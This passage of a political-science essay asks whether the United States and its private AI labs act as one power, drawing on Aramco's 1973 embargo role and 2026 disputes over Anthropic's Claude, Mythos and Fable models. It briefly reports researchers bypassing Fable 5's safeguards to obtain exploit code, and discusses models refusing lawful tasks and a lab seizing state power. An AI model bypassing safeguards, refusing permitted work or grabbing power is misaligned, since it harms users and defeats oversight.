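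A realist can account for much of this by treating country A as a single actor that accepts 10 to 40 days. The division has already shaped that range, and the other side doesn't need to know how. This works less well when a leader misjudges the people at home and signs an agreement they then reject, as Woodrow Wilson did with the Treaty of Versailles. It also works badly when groups in different countries help each other. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argues that a faction in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign demands to win at home.

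Realists could reply that Bonn was about economics, and that states unite when security is at stake. The Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles is a difficult case for them, because few treaties have had higher stakes. Still, the Senate was deciding whether the United States would join the League of Nations, and its vote did not affect who owned the American navy.

### Schweller's states that fail to balance

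Schweller goes further in *Unanswered Threats* (2006). Balancing against a threat takes money and may lead to deaths, so leaders have to persuade or compel people at home to support it. Schweller argues that they often fail when elites disagree about who the enemy is, society is badly split, or the government is too weak to risk unpopular measures. The state then "underbalances", doing too little about a threat that it could have resisted. France in the 1930s is a leading example. Much of the French right feared communism at home and an alliance with the Soviet Union, which hindered a common front against Germany.

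This objection comes from a realist. Pearson's chapter lists Schweller among the "neoclassical realists", who accept that the balance of power matters but want to bring domestic factors back into the analysis.

Waltz thought that balances of power tend to form even if some states fail to balance, and that states which respond badly to their situation suffer for it. One could say that both happened after 1940. Mearsheimer, a sympathetic critic, argues in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that this defence creates a problem for Waltz. If states often behave foolishly, the world is more competitive than Waltz described. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked so far.

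Schweller probably shows that a divided state's behavior is hard to predict, but he doesn't show that it is several states. In 1939 everyone still counted France as one great power, and Germany defeated it as a single state.

### Disagreement and ownership

Allison, Putnam and Schweller all describe governments that own, or can tax and conscript, the resources they are arguing about. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about ships and aircraft that belonged to the United States. If he had needed the ships of three competing companies, each with its own customers abroad, he would have had to find out whether the companies would provide them as well as decide which plan to follow.

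American AI is closer to that case. A lab's capability comes from its model weights (a model's trained parameters), its staff and its computing power. Private firms own or rent the weights and computing power, employ the staff, and compete with one another over all three. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) links this central role of private actors to talk of a "technopolar" order and to governments' efforts to secure "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their own digital affairs.

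Private contractors already make many of the American government's military systems, as Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*. But a company that makes fighter jets builds them for governments, hands them over, and needs Washington's permission to sell them abroad. An AI lab usually keeps its model and rents out access to the government and many other customers, most of them private.

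Disagreement inside a government makes it uncertain how the state will use its capability, but doesn't change how large that capability is. Private ownership can make the size itself uncertain. For example, Segal's figure for the American share of GPU cluster performance adds together chips that rival firms control. Whether that total measures the strength of the United States as a single actor depends on what the United States could do with those chips.

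### Three conditions for a single entry

A theorist who treats a state as one power adds up its capabilities, assumes it has one strategy towards other states, and expects other states to react to it. Each of these steps can be mistaken when private firms hold the capabilities, so there are three conditions for treating a divided state as one actor.

**The state can pool or commandeer the capability in a crisis.** Everyday separation between rival firms doesn't matter much if the government can get them to combine what they have, or take it by order, in time. That could mean within weeks, and some parts of a lab can be moved faster than others. Someone with access can copy weights in hours, and a government can redirect a data centre, but researchers can resign. Combining two labs' chips gives roughly twice as much computing power, but similar models from rival labs mostly duplicate each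 other.

A government that relies on companies' consent to pool their resources has to make concessions, as Washington did to American oil companies in 1954. Iran had nationalised its British-run oil industry, and Washington wanted a group of Western companies to restart production. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of a 1975 Senate report on the oil industry, describes how five American companies joined at the government's request. Exxon wrote that it had no particular commercial interest in the venture but was conscious of the national security interests. The companies also told the government's negotiator that talks would suffer if the government actively pressed its antitrust suit against them. The suit continued, but the Justice Department played down its complaint about their joint control of production and eventually settled, leaving in place an arrangement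 that the government had been trying to break up.

**The state controls dealings with foreign governments.** If a lab can sell capability abroad, or promise to withhold it, against its government's wishes, it could join another state's coalition. A lab can advise and lobby its government without breaking this condition, as long as the government makes the final decision on what crosses the border.

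**Outsiders respond to the state as one.** If an American lab's breakthrough leads China to build up its forces to balance against the United States, China is treating the United States as a single power, however much control Washington actually has over the lab. This condition depends on what outsiders believe, so it can hold when the other two fail, and those beliefs can be wrong.

Pooling matters most for judging what the United States could do in a war over AI. Control of foreign dealings matters more for an agreement, because a government can't promise that firms will hold back if it has no power to make them. To predict how China will react, it may be enough to know whether outsiders see the United States as one actor. Whether Washington could commandeer the labs depends on its legal powers and on how the recent disputes have gone.

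### How the Chinese military read AlphaGo

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One objection is that American companies, rather than the government, seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such systems. Patell and Guest answer that the government might buy the capability, as the Pentagon began to do in 2025 when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million. The government might also develop closer ties with the companies. Even if neither happens, adversaries might believe that the ties are close.

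The evidence about beliefs comes from Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation at Columbia University. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and measured the effect of the match using the synthetic control method. This method estimates an event's effect as the gap that opens afterwards between the real case and a blend of comparison cases that closely tracked it beforehand. Xiao found a significant increase in publications on military AI by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

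The increase alone shows only that the PLA took AI more seriously. Any other cause from about the same time would also affect the gap, and the researchers could have been excited about the technology without thinking about America. Xiao's reading of the texts is more direct evidence. In the passage Patell and Guest quote, Xiao finds that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, and that "they viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

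After the AlphaGo match, the Chinese military convened high-level seminars and symposiums, according to Lawfare. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The comparison is a bit odd, because the Soviet state launched Sputnik, while AlphaGo was built by a London company whose founders had reportedly made Google agree to keep its technology out of military use. If Chinese officers still saw a board-game program as a measure of American power, they would need little evidence to see a frontier model the same way.

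This evidence is limited to military researchers and one event ten years ago, when there were fewer labs and they had not yet begun quarreling with Washington. The same researchers might now draw finer distinctions. They may also have assumed that American firms relate to their government as Chinese firms do to theirs. Still, a military would consult the work of people like them when deciding how to respond.

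Patell and Guest's own model illustrates the possible consequences of a wrong belief. State A is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, and State B is its rival. State A may be sincere when it promises restraint, but its leaders could change. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained State A later turns aggressive, *V* what State B would then lose, and *c* what State B would lose by starting a preventive war now. State B's expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V*, so it holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If State B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it tolerates a 20 percent chance of betrayal and attacks above that.

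Patell and Guest treat State A as a unitary actor, though they know that companies hold the capability. This simplification is reasonable if rivals also see the labs and the government as one actor, but it may leave out some risk. A rival that sees them this way has to consider what the labs might do as well as what the president might do, and may take a lab's recklessness as a reason to doubt the president's promise. It would then blame the government, and perhaps attack it, for the actions of a lab the government did not control.

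### Aramco in 1973

The Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, is a test of the three conditions under pressure. It produced Saudi Arabia's oil. Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California owned it, with the Saudi government holding a quarter from the start of 1973. The American military depended on oil from the region, and by 1970 Persian Gulf countries supplied 89 percent of the oil that American forces used in Southeast Asia, according to *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history.

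The US government could have used a stake in Aramco in 1973, and it had tried to buy one thirty years earlier. In 1943 President Roosevelt declared the defence of Saudi Arabia vital to that of the United States, which let him send aid that Aramco's owners had asked for. His officials then proposed to buy the whole company. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* records that they reduced their request to one third and that the owners refused that too.

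In May of that year King Faisal threatened to nationalise Aramco's operations unless American policy towards Israel changed. According to JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974), a Senate subcommittee later reported that Aramco's four American owners had then campaigned in the United States for six months, on the king's orders, to reduce support for Israel.

War between Israel and its Arab neighbours broke out in October. After President Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid to Israel, Saudi Arabia stopped all oil shipments to the United States on October 20. The next day it formally instructed Aramco to stop the cargoes. According to MarineLink, Aramco also had to police where oil was unloaded around the world. The Saudis soon extended the ban to fuel for the American military and told the oil companies to cooperate or face nationalisation. Time's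 *Shadow over Aramco* reports that Aramco's chairman, Frank Jungers, quickly complied with the production cuts and that the company, as ordered, stopped exports to "hostile" nations, including its owners' home country.

Dawn's *Fuel crisis* (2023), a reprint of a November 1973 newspaper report, says that, according to the Pentagon, the military lost nearly half its petroleum supplies, about 300,000 barrels a day. The Pentagon said it replaced them with domestic US oil by invoking a little-used law that gave the military priority over civilian users.

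So Washington could commandeer oil from companies in Texas, ordering them to supply the military first, but not from Saudi wells. Force was the remaining option, and the Pentagon wasn't ready to use it. Its permanent presence in the Gulf was a command ship and two destroyers. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, considered having marines seize Abu Dhabi, a small oil-rich emirate, but in January 1974 he told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that his contingency plan was "piss-poor".

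Control of foreign dealings failed more completely, as the American ambassador reported in a secret cable that month (Akins, 1974, *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*). Saudi Arabia had secretly decided to resume fuel deliveries to the American navy's Sixth and Seventh Fleets. The only Saudis who knew were the king, oil minister Ahmed Zaki Yamani and Yamani's deputy. They told Jungers and asked him to arrange the transfers outside the country, to keep them out of Saudi books. Jungers instead told the oil ministry's staff to handle the deliveries. The staff knew of no such order, and one of them flew to Europe to ask Yamani about it. Yamani had to deny it, and the arrangement collapsed.

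The ambassador heard this from Yamani. Aramco had not told the embassy, though another cable from the same day suggests that its top management may have known for more than a week. An American executive had accidentally ruined his private understanding with a foreign king, on which two American fleets had depended for fuel.

The companies did more than carry out Saudi Arabia's orders. In *The Seven Sisters* (1975), a history of the big oil companies, the journalist Anthony Sampson describes how they protected the Netherlands, which was also under embargo. They kept Arab oil away from the Dutch as instructed but replaced it with other oil, tripling deliveries from Nigeria and doubling those from Iran. Dutch supplies fell by no more than the average for all countries. One executive boasted to Sampson, "We saved the world from being dictated to". Private companies had softened an embargo between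 states, which supports the view that companies can have a foreign policy.

Outsiders did respond to the United States as one actor. Saudi Arabia punished the whole country for its president's policy and saw the four oil companies as a way to pressure him. This is a clear case of a government treating private American firms as part of American power, and it worked because the firms were within Saudi Arabia's reach.

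The episode also counts against the claim in Pearson's chapter that private actors bypass the state only when little is at stake. Exxon's chairman was warning that the American economy might break down, yet senior officials who were deeply involved couldn't stop Aramco from complying. Realists can fairly answer that another state had overruled the company, so Aramco did not become a power in its own right. The oil that Americans owned on paper turned out to add to Saudi Arabia's power instead of America's.

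For AI, this makes the location of the capability at least as important as the owner's nationality. Washington's orders apply to a data centre in Virginia, as they do to an oil field in Texas. A data centre in a Gulf state is under another government's police, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large one in Abu Dhabi. A lab can keep a copy of its weights in the United States, whereas Aramco could not copy an oil field, but a host government could still seize the chips or cut off the electricity. If American labs came to depend on foreign sites for much of their computing power, a single entry for the United States would overstate what Washington could use in a crisis.

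## Who has the final say over American AI labs

Waltz expected states to leave companies alone for long periods and then remake the rules "when the crunch comes". The American government had two such confrontations with Anthropic in 2026. Early in the year, the Pentagon and the company fell out over what the military could do with its model Claude. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to two new models. These cases would count against Waltz's claim if a lab had ignored an order and carried on, or if Washington had backed down without gaining anything.

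A government may have any of three powers over a lab. It may be able to refuse the lab's products, stop the lab from releasing a model, or direct the lab, which means making it build or supply something against its will. Any customer can refuse a product, so a government with only that power would have no more authority over a lab than a large bank has. A government that can stop a release controls what the lab sells abroad, which is one condition for treating a divided state as one actor. Another condition is that the state can pool its firms' capability in a crisis, which probably requires the power to direct them.

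### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The best account of their dispute with its maker is federal judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputes.

The Pentagon's terms for using Claude were looser than those for commercial customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

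In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that these concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other suppliers and would never let one hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel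 it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Following Trump's order, the government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week.

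Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was the most dangerous of these measures for the company. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the military, so a ban that held up would have made them choose between the two. Anthropic could have lost the computing power it needs to run Claude without Washington ordering it to do anything.

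### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. The older law, a 2010 provision on military procurement, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

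Lin ruled on this designation on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had largely abandoned that argument. Anthropic had no access to a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which it blamed on Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin doubted that too. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance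 to respond. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

Challenges to designations under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, quotes the judges as weighing "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

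On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the opinion in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. The majority worried that a model with such restrictions might fail during an operation. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

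Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
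|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement provision, 2010 | Supply chain security law, 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The majority in Washington worried that a model's training might lead it to refuse a task at a bad moment, even without sabotage, which is a more reasonable concern than Michael's original one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said at the hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". But this is true of every lab's models. Anthropic differed from other labs in refusing to sign the clause, so the ruling may let the Pentagon exclude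 any lab whose terms it finds unacceptable.

Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its 13 October petition for rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors, without evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed a temporary order that Lin issued in March, before her final ruling.

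The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, since even Lin agreed that the Pentagon can refuse to use Claude. The judges disagreed about how much the government may do to a company beyond refusing its product. The refusal settled very little, because the Pentagon didn't get its clause and Anthropic lost its contracts.

### Two models withdrawn in a day

The second crunch began with an order that seemed to leave releases to the labs. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the government began deciding how to handle such systems. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, followed on 2 June. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking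 and cyber agency, to decide which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes all of this as voluntary and specifies that nothing in that part of it authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

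A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to both versions by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

The directive was an export control, a rule governing the sale of sensitive technology abroad. American export law can also treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the country as an export, and this directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern,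 and that the company disagreed with the order but was complying with it.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code.

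On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but refused more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

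This is the year's strongest evidence of final authority. Washington made Anthropic withdraw its best model on the day it asked, from customers in allied countries as well as at home, and then set terms for its return. If Anthropic's account of the flaw is right, the government got its way on weak grounds, which shows more authority than winning with a strong case would have. In return for lifting the suspension after less than three weeks, the government got a stricter filter and new obligations for the company. Some of these built on work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it's hard to say how much the suspension added.

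The directive covered only access by foreigners. Its terms did not stop Anthropic from training new models or its American staff from using the suspended ones. A lab can learn a lot and do a lot of research with a model it never sells, so a government that can stop releases may still have little control over what happens inside the lab.

Stopping a model also has drawbacks for the government. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order affected the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos. It also notes that Chinese open models were starting to show similar hacking abilities. Washington couldn't stop China's Moonshot AI, so the longer it held back Anthropic's model, the smaller the American lead would become. Some outlets gave this as the reason for the reversal, but the government has not confirmed it.

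### Is the review really voluntary?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models in late June, but at the government's request it released them on 26 June to a small group instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group was about 20 companies, all approved by the government. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

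No known order forced OpenAI to limit the launch, but the request changed its plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that it replaced the open launch the company had planned. His reasons for agreeing are less clear. OpenAI also described a short preview as the best way to reach a wider release, so he may have judged that cooperating was quicker than arguing. But he made the decision two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's best models.

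In July the government also reportedly gained a say over who gets the labs' most sensitive models. Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government now had to approve both partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary.

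In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but the government did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto" licensing. His *Lawfare* article, Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. It does this without explicit authority from Congress, and the June suspension serves as a threat to every lab.

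Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary system of preapproval. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for lawmakers in July, says the June order stops short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

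Both descriptions can be right, because one is about the framework's text and the other is about how companies behave under it. In an ordinary licensing system, releasing a product without a licence breaks a published rule. This framework has no such rule, but a lab that releases a model against the government's wishes risks another letter like the one of 12 June. The labs will probably take that risk seriously as long as they think Washington would send such a letter. For now, the framework probably works much like a licence, but it is less secure than a law because a court could rule against the next directive or a new president could drop the whole arrangement. The government lifted the June directive before any court could test it.

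The people who test the models may also be becoming less independent of the president. They work at a centre inside the Commerce Department that took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and raises concerns about the centre's independence. If the change lasts, decisions about releases will be made closer to the president, which may make the tests less trustworthy. It would also make the US government a little more like the unitary actor that realists assume.

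### No order to build

Washington did not make a lab build a model against its will in either dispute. Hegseth came closest when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that had given the military priority for domestic oil in 1973. Lin noted that this threat was hard to reconcile with the designation that followed, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant that it was a danger.

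Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic, so nobody knows whether the courts would have let him compel it. Even a successful order might not have achieved much beyond the existing model. Anthropic's engineers would not have had to do any work to remove the two restrictions, which were contract terms, but training a new model for autonomous weapons would take a great deal of work from people who could resign. The government would also have had to trust the result. Michael's memorandum warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and a lab working under compulsion would be a more plausible source of hidden flaws than one that had only lost a contract dispute.

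The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 is a better candidate. Anthropic trained it with the government to get the export controls lifted, although it believed the flaw was minor. So a government can get a lab to change a product by holding up its release. Conner worries that an administration might use the same method to secretly dictate what models can say, though he gives no example of this happening. But getting a lab to change a product is still far from setting its research goals or making two labs combine their work. A presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI for national security doesn't go that far either. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

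### What Washington needed from Anthropic

The government was also a customer that found Claude hard to give up. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it, and Hegseth said that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services in the meantime. The Pentagon's instructions in March gave its offices 180 days, which ran to early September. During part of this time the United States was at war with Iran, and Claude supported American operations there. In April, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military acknowledged using AI tools in the war while insisting that humans made the final decisions. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat to national security and then given itself until September to stop relying on it, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court.

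Other agencies were eager for the company's newer models. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA were already deploying it and that the White House budget office was preparing to give other agencies access. Less than two months earlier, the president had written, "We don't need it, we don't want it", and told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

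This gave Anthropic less power than one might expect because of how the Pentagon runs Claude. A model on the department's own systems is a fixed copy that Anthropic can't change, watch or turn off. To update it, the company has to supply a new model, which the department tests first. Musk, by contrast, could decide from day to day whether Ukraine had Starlink coverage. Anthropic could only have withheld the next model, and the Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of the break. Anthropic also didn't try to use what leverage it had, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

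Several American labs were close to one another in ability, so Hegseth could do without Claude, and the labs' rivalry strengthened Washington's bargaining position. Withholding a model would matter much more if it were far better than all the others.

### How each side reads the record

The administration and its supporters saw the 2026 dispute as a question of who commands the armed forces. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, but he thinks she gave too little weight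 to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military can't do without keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic believes the government punished it for disagreeing, but it doesn't claim to be above the government. In February Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". In June, while complaining about the suspension, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner also thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he objects to one president doing it in secret.

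These disputes were about which parts of the state should have the last word over a lab, and under what rules. Nobody argued that a lab should have the last word against the state. This fits Waltz's account well. The administration disclaimed any licensing system on 2 June and pulled two models from the market ten days later. Both companies did what the government wanted on releases while objecting in public.

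Lin's ruling is compatible with Waltz's view even though a company beat the president, because the company won in an American court, under the American constitution, and the court is part of the state. Anthropic's best defence depended on its being inside the American system, and the appeals court in Washington could still leave it with less protection than it had in August.

Anthropic did keep its two restrictions, however, despite its government's opposition and the loss of contracts and, by its own account in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), billions of dollars in business. It therefore has a strategy of its own, which is a reason not to treat it as a mere instrument of Washington. But it lacked final authority, at least over what it could release, and that is enough to include it in Washington's entry.

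The case for counting the United States and its AI labs as a single power is therefore strong for exports and releases, but much weaker for a wartime effort that needed the labs' active help. The case also rests mostly on the experience of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has to obey the same export rules, but it is far richer than either, its AI laboratory is in London, and it doesn't depend on a single product. It might be able to hold out against the government for longer.

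## Party control, state shareholdings and nationalisation

The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it made the company withdraw two models in June 2026. China's national AI fund owns shares in DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's founder still runs the company. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to control. A better guide is how much the government decides, which can range from setting general rules to making all the decisions an owner would make.

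### A scale of state control

| Relation | What the government decides | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length regulation | General rules for all firms | One entry, but of uncertain strength |
| Licensing | Which products a firm may release or export | One entry, reliable for releases and exports |
| State shareholding | Anything from nothing to a veto | Depends on votes and special rights |
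| Party or ministry direction | A firm's goals, projects or senior staff | One entry, reliable for most purposes |
| Full public ownership | Everything an owner decides | One entry, and the labs drop off a list of companies |

Under arm's-length regulation, a lab obeys the same kinds of law as a bank or an airline and chooses its own research, customers and partners. The government still has final authority because it could pass a stricter law, but adding up the labs' capabilities may overstate what the country could use in a crisis.

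Under licensing, a lab needs the government's permission for releases and exports, so the government can stop a lab but not direct it. The American review of new models is officially voluntary but close to licensing.

State shareholdings are harder to judge than party control or nationalisation. A share usually brings a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. A government with a 1 percent stake and a veto over sales has more influence than one with 10 percent of the non-voting stock, which brings only money. If a single state body holds the voting rights to large stakes in every lab, the labs are no longer fully independent rivals, even if each keeps its name and chief executive.

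Under party or ministry direction, officials tell a firm what to work on or who should run it, though private shareholders may still collect dividends. Officials can then realistically pool the capabilities of several firms, so it makes more sense to add those capabilities together. Firms can still delay, or tell officials what they want to hear.

A government that owns the labs outright can appoint their managers and merge them, but it can also let them compete. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The two designed rival warheads for decades, but the United States still counted as one nuclear power.

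A country counts as one state whether it regulates its AI companies lightly or nationalises them, though treating it as a single actor is easier to defend after nationalisation. The count of companies does change, and full nationalisation would put the five American labs under one owner.

### When a firm controls the state

Firms can also influence governments. Segal worries that a lab with superintelligence could seize power, and Bremmer thought Musk had tried something like a buyout of the state in 2025.

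If a lab took over the US government, the United States would still be one power, because its territory, taxes and armed forces would remain under a single authority, though different people would run it. The lab would no longer count separately, just as if the government had nationalised it. Nationalisation and a corporate coup therefore produce the same count, which is a good reason not to read too much into it. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American promise would care a great deal about which had happened.

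A partial takeover, by contrast, could leave a country with two final authorities. If a lab controlled the government's cyber weapons while the army still obeyed the president, and neither the lab nor the president could overrule the other, the country would count as two powers for as long as that lasted.

### How Beijing steers AI firms

China uses several of these kinds of control at once.

Party cells are the most widespread form of Party or state influence in Chinese companies. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more full members, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private one, the cell usually has no formal vote, but it gives the Party a presence inside the firm. Relatively few of the industry's leaders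 seem to be Party members. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by the ownership-tracing company WireScreen, counts seven members among 52 leading figures on a 2025 list. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

**Special management shares**, or golden shares, are small state holdings with special rights. Sayari (2026), a corporate-data company, describes them as a way for media and technology companies to take foreign and private money and grow without the government losing its influence. In the clearest example, a fund set up by China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. According to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald, the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, and the subsidiary appointed a new director with the same name as an official at the regulator. In 2016, China's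 media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content.

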